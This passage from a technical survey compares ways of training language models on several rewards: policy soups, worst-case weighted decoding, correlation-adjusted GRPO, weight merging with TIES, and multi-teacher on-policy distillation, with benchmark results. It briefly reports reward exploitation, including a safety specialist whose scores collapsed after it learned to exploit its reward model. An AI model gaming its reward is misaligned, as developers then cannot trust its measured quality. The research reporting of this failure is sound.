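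Interpolating between a loosely and a strictly trained policy reproduced the trade-off found by training a separate policy for each level of strictness. Extrapolating past the strict policy made programs even faster. With weights of 2 on the strict policy and −1 on the loose one, the merged policy's programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict policy's on problems both solved. The solve rate barely changed up to weights of 1.5 and −0.5. At much more extreme weights, the model ran out of tokens before finishing its answers, and the 7-billion-parameter model broke down at less extreme weights than the 32-billion-parameter one.

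Zheng and colleagues scored every policy on held-out problems with the full set of tests, so exploiting the loose reward did not raise a policy's score. These scores are better evidence about reward exploitation than a trade-off curve drawn with the training rewards. But the objectives are unusually compatible, because every program that passes the strict tests also passes the loose ones.

### Users who want opposite things

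In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained one specialist policy for each preference in three opposed pairs. Answers could suit a primary school pupil or a doctoral student, be concise or thorough, and be friendly or unfriendly. Each simulated user had one preference from each pair, which gave eight combinations. The developer would average the three matching specialists for each user.

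This design tests whether a policy can be simple, thorough and friendly at once. It never averages opposing preferences, so it doesn't test what to do when a child and an expert must share one answer. Serving each user separately avoids that problem, and the earlier arguments about fairness apply only when users have to share an answer.

The joint alternative was a single policy trained on the mean of the three rewards, with the user's three preferences given in its prompt. It learned all eight combinations of preferences in one run. Joint training can therefore avoid a new run for each weighting if the developer knows the possible preferences in advance.

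Leaving out ties, GPT-4 preferred the soups to the joint policy in 53.0% of comparisons, while human judges preferred the joint policy in 56.2%. The human result deserves more weight because GPT-4 had also supplied the preference labels for training. Neither margin is large, and the test used only 50 prompts, which Jang and colleagues also used to choose which checkpoint of each policy to evaluate.

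Soups had a clearer advantage when two new styles, sassy and sarcastic, were added. The soups needed two more specialists, while the joint policy had to be retrained on all sixteen combinations. GPT-4 preferred the soups 59.1% of the time, but no humans judged this comparison.

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) combines the two routes in one network. All objectives share the network's body, but each has its own final layer, or head, which turns the body's output into logits. Preference pairs for one objective train that objective's head and the shared body. At inference, the user chooses how to weight the heads' logits. Because only a final linear layer differs between objectives, weighting the heads' logits (the local product) gives the same policy as weighting their parameters (the soup).

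The experiments covered mathematics, human values such as helpfulness and honesty, and tutoring conversations. Changing the weights on the heads moved the model smoothly towards the chosen objective with little effect on the others. A reward model that scores each step of an answer was also used to guide decoding. This search helped most where a program could check the answer, while subjective objectives gained more from training. A plausible reason is that subjective scores are noisy, and searching hard against a noisy score is likely to find answers that it rates too highly.

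### Protecting the worst-off objective

A weighted sum can reach a high total by sacrificing one objective. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, instead choose the weights that are worst for the policy, and then the best policy for those weights:

$$\max_\pi \min_w \; \lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

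$V_g$ predicts the final reward on objective $g$ from a partial response, and λ corresponds to 1/β. For any fixed weights, the best policy has the usual closed form. Finding the worst weights is then a convex problem, so an iterative method can solve it.

The reference policy generates 16 continuations of 16 tokens each. The algorithm estimates the worst weights from the predicted rewards, keeps the continuation with the highest weighted value and repeats. Suppose one continuation has predicted rewards of 5 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and another has 2 for both. The first has the higher weighted value under equal weights, but the second does when harmlessness gets more than 60% of the weight. This method combines reward estimates, so it needs no specialist policies.

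Son and colleagues tested it with Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, on conversations with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a win when the lower of a response's two scores exceeded the lower score of the reference policy's response. GPT-4o judged both objectives:

| Method | Worst-case win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding with worst-case weights | 59.1% | at most 27.7 |
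| Policy fine-tuned on that decoder's responses | 57.9% | 8.5 |
| Decoding with equal weights | 57.6% | at most 28.1 |
| Joint training with GRPO | 54.6% | 336 |
| Joint training with direct preference optimisation | 52.8% | 0.5 |

The advantage over equal weights is small enough to be due to chance. The comparison with joint training doesn't match policies by distance from the reference, since the two jointly trained policies moved either very far from it or hardly at all. A stronger KL penalty might have improved the GRPO policy. Soups and local products of GRPO specialists also had a lower worst-case reward, as measured by the reward models, than equal-weight decoding.

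The method compares raw scores across objectives, even though each reward model's scores have an arbitrary offset. If one reward model always gives lower scores than the others, its objective gets most of the weight regardless of how well the policy does on it. Raising λ in the conversation test shifted the weight towards harmlessness, and safety had the lowest of five scores in another test. A developer may want more weight on these objectives, but the scale of the scores determines the weighting.

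Worst-case weights still beat equal weights with up to ten objectives drawn from a dataset of human values, although both gave a lower worst-case reward as the number of objectives grew. Decoding was about ten times slower than sampling from one policy. The fine-tuned version removed that delay and kept most of the benefit.

### Correlated rewards in joint training

With several rewards, GRPO adds them up, subtracts the average total for the group of responses to a prompt and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out that this standard deviation depends on how the rewards vary together:

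$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_l R_l\Big) = \sum_l\sum_m \mathrm{Cov}(R_l, R_m).$$

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the total reward, which is smaller when the rewards conflict than when they rise and fall together. Suppose three responses earn 3 and 0, 0 and 3, and 1.6 and 1.5 on two rewards. The totals are 3, 3 and 3.1, so the differences between the responses almost cancel. After the division, the advantages are −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, the same as if the last total were 13. If the extra 0.1 is noise, the policy still learns from it as strongly as from a difference of 10. GRPO is therefore most likely to amplify errors on prompts where the objectives are directly opposed.

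Hu and colleagues are more concerned that rewards with a large scale dominate the divisor. Their method replaces each covariance with a correlation, which doesn't depend on the rewards' scale, and leaves the sum of rewards unchanged. The replacement doesn't prevent the amplification in the example, where the correlation is close to −1.

The coding experiments trained models on seven rewards, including valid syntax, passing all tests and running quickly. Across four benchmarks, the new divisor raised the average share of problems solved by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points over GRPO, depending on model size. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 47.6% before training, 47.3% after training with GRPO and 51.5% after training with the new divisor. The benchmarks use held-out problems with real tests, so the gains aren't just higher training rewards. However, the new divisor also changes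 the overall size of the updates, which may account for part of the improvement. Most of the seven rewards also support each other, since a program must compile before it can pass a test.

Correlation can also change how much each reward counts. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, consider rewards that the developer first rescales to equal variance and then adds with weights $w$. The covariance of the sum with reward $k$ is

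$$w_k + \sum_{j \ne k} w_j\rho_{jk},$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between two rewards. With weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for format, and a correlation of 0.5, the covariances are 1.25 and 1.0. Format has half the weight but 80% of the covariance, because the part it shares with accuracy enters the sum twice. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the weights mean. If the developer really values each point of each reward at its stated weight, nothing needs correcting. Training separate specialists doesn't change this either, since the product of specialists targets the same sum.

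Olaleye and colleagues tried removing the shared part by transforming the rewards so that they are uncorrelated before adding them. The correction can go too far. With two rewards weighted $a > b$, it gives the less important reward a negative weight whenever the correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, this threshold is a correlation of 0.55. In a mathematics task with those weights, the accuracy and format rewards had a correlation of about 0.98. The corrected weights were 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format, so training penalized correct formatting, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

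On tool-calling tasks with three or four rewards, the method raised the average training reward by almost 4% over GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward separately. The reward was higher in all ten paired runs. Accuracy on held-out tasks was slightly lower with three rewards, which could be chance, and 0.03 lower with four. Most comparisons of soups, products and joint training score policies only with their training rewards, and the new method would have come out ahead on that measure.

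## Joint training against merging in large language models

Helpfulness and brevity conflict within the same response, but developers of large models more often want to combine skills, such as mathematics and programming, whose rewards apply to different prompts. They can train one model jointly on the prompts and rewards of every domain, or train a specialist for each domain and merge them. Several trials in 2026 compared these options directly. A program checked most of the answers, so the results are better evidence of quality than scores from the reward models used in training.

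### A near-tie across five domains

*To Mix or To Merge* covers mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agentic tasks, in which the model calls tools over several turns. Every model started from the same checkpoint of Qwen3-4B, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 14 million examples. In the joint run, each batch mixed the five domains, and each response received only its own domain's reward. To produce the merged model, the researchers combined five specialists through multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

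| Benchmark | Before reward training | Specialist for that domain | Distilled from five specialists | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
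| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| Average | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.6 | 61.2 |

Joint training finished 0.4 points behind distillation but took only 58.3% of the GPU hours. Both models did slightly better on average than the specialists in their own domains, so the domains helped each other more than they interfered. The joint model beat the agentic specialist, which had trained for 400 steps, even though agentic prompts made up only 12% of the joint run's data, the equivalent of about 120 of its 1,000 steps. The mathematics specialist scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, beating the science specialist.

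Some interference does not show up in the averages. The joint model was more accurate than the mathematics specialist on one AIME 2025 problem (55% against 5%) but less accurate on another (58% against 81%).

The researchers also compared the routes at an equal number of total training steps. Five specialists trained for 200 steps each averaged 57.0 after merging, while the joint model averaged 61.2 after 1,000 steps. At the rates of the longer runs, the five short runs would have taken about 7,900 GPU hours before merging, compared with 10,051 for the joint run. This difference in compute may explain part of the joint model's lead.

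### TIES and the trouble with plain averages

Merging the specialists' weights directly takes almost no compute, but the method makes a large difference:

| Way of merging the five specialists | Average over the nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Plain average of weights | 53.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.2 |
| TIES | 61.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' responses | 60.5 |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 61.6 |

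Task arithmetic adds up the changes that training made to each specialist's weights, multiplies the total by a chosen coefficient, and adds the result to the starting checkpoint. TIES also combines these changes but is meant to remove conflicts between them. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) describes TIES in three steps. First, it sets all but the largest changes in each specialist to zero. Next, it adds up the remaining changes to each parameter to determine whether that parameter should rise or fall. Finally, it averages only the changes in that direction.

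Suppose the five changes to one parameter, after the first step, are +0.4, +0.2, −0.3, 0 and 0. Their sum is positive (+0.3), so TIES averages only the positive changes, +0.4 and +0.2, and raises the parameter by 0.3. A plain average of all five would raise it by only 0.06.

The theory of merged policies shows why such small changes are a problem for domain specialists. Suppose each specialist differs from the reference policy only on its own domain. On a mathematics prompt, four of the five specialists are then identical to the reference, and their equal-weight product is proportional to

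$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{maths}}(x,y)}{5\beta}\Big).$$

This is the policy for a KL penalty five times as large as the one used in training. If weight averaging behaves like the product, as it should for small weight changes, the averaged model loses much of what each specialist learned. The sum of the five rewards is a better target, since only one of them applies to any prompt. Task arithmetic and TIES can get closer to that sum because they don't have to shrink each specialist's weight change to a fifth of its size.

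### Judging its own reasoning

The joint model had become much worse at judging its own solutions, a skill that no reward had trained. The researchers tested each model on problems with known answers. In one version of the test, they gave the model only its reasoning, and it had to decide whether that reasoning was enough to support a correct final answer. The checkpoint before reward training scored 83.3, the weight-merged model 82.3 and the distilled model 81.0, but the joint model scored only 58.1. On instruction following, it scored 27.5. The gap was much smaller when the models were given only their final answers. The joint model then scored 73.9, the distilled model 78.9 and the weight-merged model 80.6.

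*To Mix or To Merge* attributes the drop to interference between domains, but the joint model had also trained for 2.5 times as many steps as any specialist. Across the models tested, those that did better on the tasks tended to judge the reasoning worse, so longer training might have caused the drop. The scoring may also exaggerate the drop, because the researchers counted a model's answer as "insufficient" if it gave no readable verdict. A model that ignored the requested format could therefore score badly even if its judgement was sound.

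### A tie on AppWorld

McClendon compared joint training and merging on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks across several simulated apps and hidden tests check the result. One Qwen3-8B specialist trained on easy tasks, another on medium-difficulty tasks, and a joint model on both. McClendon merged the specialists with TIES and with RAM+, which averages the parameters that both specialists changed and amplifies those that only one changed.

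Before reward training, the model completed 6.6% of the 168 test tasks. The two specialists completed 12.5% and 13.7%, the merged models 14.3% with TIES and 15.5% with RAM+, and the joint model 16.1%. The joint model solved 14 tasks that the RAM+ model didn't, and failed 13 that the RAM+ model solved. No difference between the trained models was statistically significant, but the test could easily have missed a difference of several points, especially since 63 of the tasks were so hard that no model solved more than one of them.

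Joint training does better on a finer measure, with the joint model passing 54% of each task's tests on average, compared with 45% and 46% for the merged models. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of tasks. McClendon warns against treating the merged models' lower scores as a loss of ability, partly because these models beat the medium-difficulty specialist on completed tasks but not on partial credit. That is weak evidence, because TIES led by only one completed task and RAM+ by three. A stronger reason for caution is that McClendon trained each model only once, and another run might have given a different gap.

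The specialists' weight changes were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10. Where both specialists changed a parameter, the changes were in the same direction 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. TIES therefore had no consistent agreement to use, which may be why the choice of merging method mattered so little.

### Agents whose weights could not be merged

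In *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that merging weights failed badly. They trained Qwen3-8B specialists for four tasks: airline customer service, telecom customer service, sudoku and mastermind. Another model played the customer in the two service tasks. The table shows how often a model would succeed on all four attempts at the same problem.

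| Model | Airline | Telecom | Sudoku | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 26.5% | 44.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Specialist for that task | 33.6% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 38.7% |
| Plain average of four specialists | 37.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Task arithmetic | 33.1% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Joint reward training | 34.1% | 54.9% | 84.6% | 48.0% |
| Two-phase distillation | 33.2% | 69.4% | 81.0% | 43.1% |

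Wang and colleagues found that the airline specialist's weights dominated the merged model because they had moved much further from the starting point than the other specialists' weights. Most of that movement came from supervised fine-tuning before the reward training. The two game specialists were trained without this stage, and averaging only those two gave much better results. On a single attempt, the averaged model solved 88.2% of sudokus and 46.6% of mastermind games, compared with 92.8% and 77.3% for the specialists.

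The same merging methods worked well on mathematics and coding specialists built from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Every merged model scored within 3 points of the specialists.

The joint result comes from a short final phase rather than a full joint run. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the specialists' responses, then trained it on all four rewards with the same small budget they gave distillation. Training became unstable, so they reported the best checkpoint before the collapse. That checkpoint still did better than the distilled model on both games and was much worse only on telecom. The experiment is stronger evidence against averaging these specialists than against joint training.

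### How multi-teacher on-policy distillation works

Distillation avoids the problem of incompatible weights because it trains the student to match what the specialists would write. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, give the procedure that they developed at Xiaomi:

1. Fine-tune a base model on general data. The resulting checkpoint is the starting point for the student and for every specialist.
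2. Train one specialist per domain from that checkpoint, using whatever rewards suit the domain, and then freeze the specialists.
3. Draw prompts from all the domains and have the student write a response to each.
4. Run the specialist for the prompt's domain on the student's response, to find the probability that it gives each token.
5. Make each token more likely if the specialist gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if it gives it a lower one. Then repeat from step 3 with new prompts.

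In the simplest version, the training signal for the token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{specialist}}(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the prompt and the response so far. If the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the specialist gives it 60%, the signal is +1.1. If the specialist gives it only 2%, the signal is −2.3. Ma and colleagues limit it to between −5 and 5. The student gets a signal for every token, whereas ordinary reward training often gives one score for a whole response.

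Wang and colleagues use a small example to show why the student should learn from its own responses. The prompt is either 0 or 1. The student writes one reasoning token and then an answer, which has to match the prompt. Its answer can depend on the prompt only through the reasoning token. The specialists always answer correctly, but their reasoning token is random.

A student fine-tuned on the specialists' responses learns, like them, to choose the reasoning token at random. That token then carries no information about the prompt, so the student is right only half the time. On-policy distillation penalises every wrong answer the student produces, so the student can learn to copy the prompt into its reasoning and then into its answer. But this works only if the student already answers 0 or 1 some of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tune on the specialists' responses first and then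 switch to on-policy distillation. These are the two phases in their title.

### Distillation against a full joint run

In a larger-scale experiment, Ma and colleagues compared their method with joint training. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. Each score is the share of the specialists' improvement that the combined model achieved, averaged over the three domains.

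| Method | Share of the specialists' improvement |
|---|---|
| Joint training | 88% |
| Training on one domain after another | 78% |
| Plain average of weights | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' responses | 82% |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 94% |

The distilled model beats the joint model on this measure, but the differences in ordinary scores are modest. The distilled model solved 50.4% of the software engineering tasks, compared with 48.8% for the joint model. The joint model was slightly ahead on two of the five benchmarks, AIME 2025 and IFEval.

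Ma and colleagues also report that distillation needs far fewer samples than joint training. In instruction following and software engineering, distillation levelled off after about 25,000 to 30,000 samples per domain, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000. These figures exclude the samples already used to train the specialists, between 150,000 and 175,000 each. If a developer has no specialists yet, the samples for distillation are in addition to those needed to train them.

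A stronger teacher can produce a weaker student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger Qwen model from outside the project, the student's AIME 2025 score fell from 51.5% to 45.6%. In a version that matched the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%. The KL divergence between the teacher's and student's token probabilities was about five times as large as with the original specialist. Specialists that share the student's starting point are therefore easier to learn from.

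### Merging first, then distilling

Starting a student as the average of its teachers can put it closer to all of them. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, tested this with five specialists in tasks that combine text and images, such as reading documents, operating software and understanding physical spaces. The table shows average scores over the five domains.

| Model | Before distillation | After 50 updates |
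|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| Supervised training on all domains | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Document specialist | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Equal-weight merge of five specialists | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Best specialist in each domain | 70.9 | – |

Before distillation, the merged model scored about as well as the original model did after 200 distillation updates. Fifty updates then closed two thirds of the gap between the merged model and the best specialists. The improvement was largest on benchmarks where the relevant specialist had the biggest lead. Tuning the merging coefficients raised the score before distillation but brought no clear benefit afterwards.

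However, the document specialist was better than the merged model before distillation and almost equal to it afterwards. The specialist had started from a checkpoint that Chang and colleagues had already fine-tuned on all the domains, so it was nearly a generalist. The joint baseline used only supervised training, so the trial can't show whether merging beats joint training with rewards.

Liang and colleagues studied a harder case, with six specialists that had each gone through large-scale supervised fine-tuning and then reward training. Averaging the specialists' weights recovered 24% of their improvement, TIES recovered 42%, and ordinary multi-teacher distillation recovered 30%. A longer recipe recovered 97%. It starts from the averaged model, trains mostly on prompts that a specialist solves and the original student doesn't, and gives every specialist equal weight in the loss. It also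 uses a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher to keep the student close to its starting point.

These percentages make small differences look large. The specialists averaged 73.7 and the original student 70.1, so each tenth of a point is nearly 3% of the improvement. Some steps still clearly mattered. Without its final refinement stage, the recipe recovered 91% of the improvement, and also removing the extra teacher lowered that by 30 percentage points. Averaging the loss over all tokens lowered it by about as much, because specialists with long responses then dominated training.

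### What separates success from failure

The next table compares the five distillation trials by the share of the specialists' average improvement that each merged model kept. Values above 100% mean that the merged model beat the specialists on average. The value for Wang and colleagues is based on success on all four attempts.

| Trial | How the specialists trained | Plain average | TIES, task arithmetic or tuned merge | Best distillation |
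|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Rewards only | 47% | 107% | 111% |
| Ma and colleagues | Rewards only | 33% | 86% | 94% |
| Chang and colleagues | Supervised, then rewards | 74% | 81% | 92% |
| Liang and colleagues | Large-scale supervised, then rewards | 24% | 42% | 97% |
| Wang and colleagues | Rewards; two also supervised | Worse than the start | Worse than the start | 109% |

Weight merging seems to fail in two ways. When the specialists were trained only on rewards, plain averaging shrank each one's changes too much, and TIES or task arithmetic fixed most of the problem. When supervised training had moved some specialists a long way, rescaling the changes helped much less. Chang and colleagues did better despite supervised training, possibly because the document and software specialists had both started from checkpoints trained on all the domains.

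The trials differ in model size, tasks and number of specialists, so the table alone can't establish the cause. But there is also evidence within single trials, including the airline specialist's unusually large change and an experiment in which Liang and colleagues gradually moved the student's weights towards each specialist's. Business understanding improved early, but general reasoning and agentic tasks hardly improved, or got worse, until the weights were close to the specialist's. An average that moves the weights only a seventh of the way towards each specialist's can't capture those skills.

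The distance between the specialists and the student also seems to affect which distillation loss works best. Ma and colleagues, whose specialists were close to the student, did slightly better with a signal for only the token the student wrote. In Chang and colleagues' trial, that signal raised the score by 0.5 points in 50 updates, while comparing many possible tokens at each position raised it by 1.7 to 2.0. Liang and colleagues also recovered much less with the single-token signal.

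### What developers use

Developers have shifted towards training separate specialists. According to *To Mix or To Merge*, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used joint reward training. Wang and colleagues describe an intermediate step in DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developers fine-tuned one model on the specialists' responses, then used joint reward training to recover small performance losses. Liang and colleagues name DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that use multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers also used an earlier checkpoint of the student as a teacher for areas that no specialist covered. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling five specialists, including ones for software engineering, terminal use and web coding. Google has at least tested policy averaging, in the WARP experiments with Gemma 7B, but with one reward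 instead of several domains.

Two developers compare the student with its teachers in detail. For MiMo-V2-Flash, a Xiaomi model with 309 billion parameters, Ma and colleagues report that the student matched or beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks. On IFBench, its score rose from 55.4 to 66.7, short of the specialist's 68.9. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives similar results for its two specialists. The merged model scored 67.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, against 62.2 for the agentic specialist, but 40.2 on DeepSWE, against 43.4. These comparisons show that distillation kept most of the specialists' skills, but neither includes a jointly trained model, so they don't show that joint training would have done worse.

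Developers may also prefer specialists for practical reasons. Ma and colleagues point out that separate teams can work in parallel, and that a failed run in one domain doesn't force the others to restart. Beam's developers had such a failure when they first trained the specialist for conversation and safety. Its scores peaked early and then collapsed because the policy had learned to exploit the reward model.

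### One reward and one teacher per prompt

Almost all of these trials assign each prompt to one domain, with one reward and one teacher. In theory, joint training and merging then have the same target, because on each prompt the ideal joint policy matches the ideal specialist for that domain. Their results differ because training is imperfect and several skills must fit into one set of weights.

These trials therefore measure interference between skills. A developer can't use them to decide how to combine five reward models that disagree about one response, or whether a review should be blunt or gentle. The trials also offer little evidence about over-optimisation, because most of the rewards come from checking an answer or running tests rather than from predicting what people would like.

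Beam's developers made a partial exception for following instructions, answering questions about supplied documents and handling long texts. For each response in these areas, they chose one of the two specialists at random, with equal probability, to supervise the student. Over many responses, the average loss is the same as if both specialists supervised every response, so training moves the student towards the product of their next-token probabilities. On the long-document test AA-LCR, the student scored 78.7, compared with 66.3 for the agentic specialist and 78.0 for the other.

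The developers also tested whether the student switched between its teachers' habits depending on how a prompt looked. They placed hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. But the models sometimes did not respond to small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger conversational cues before they behaved like the conversation specialist.
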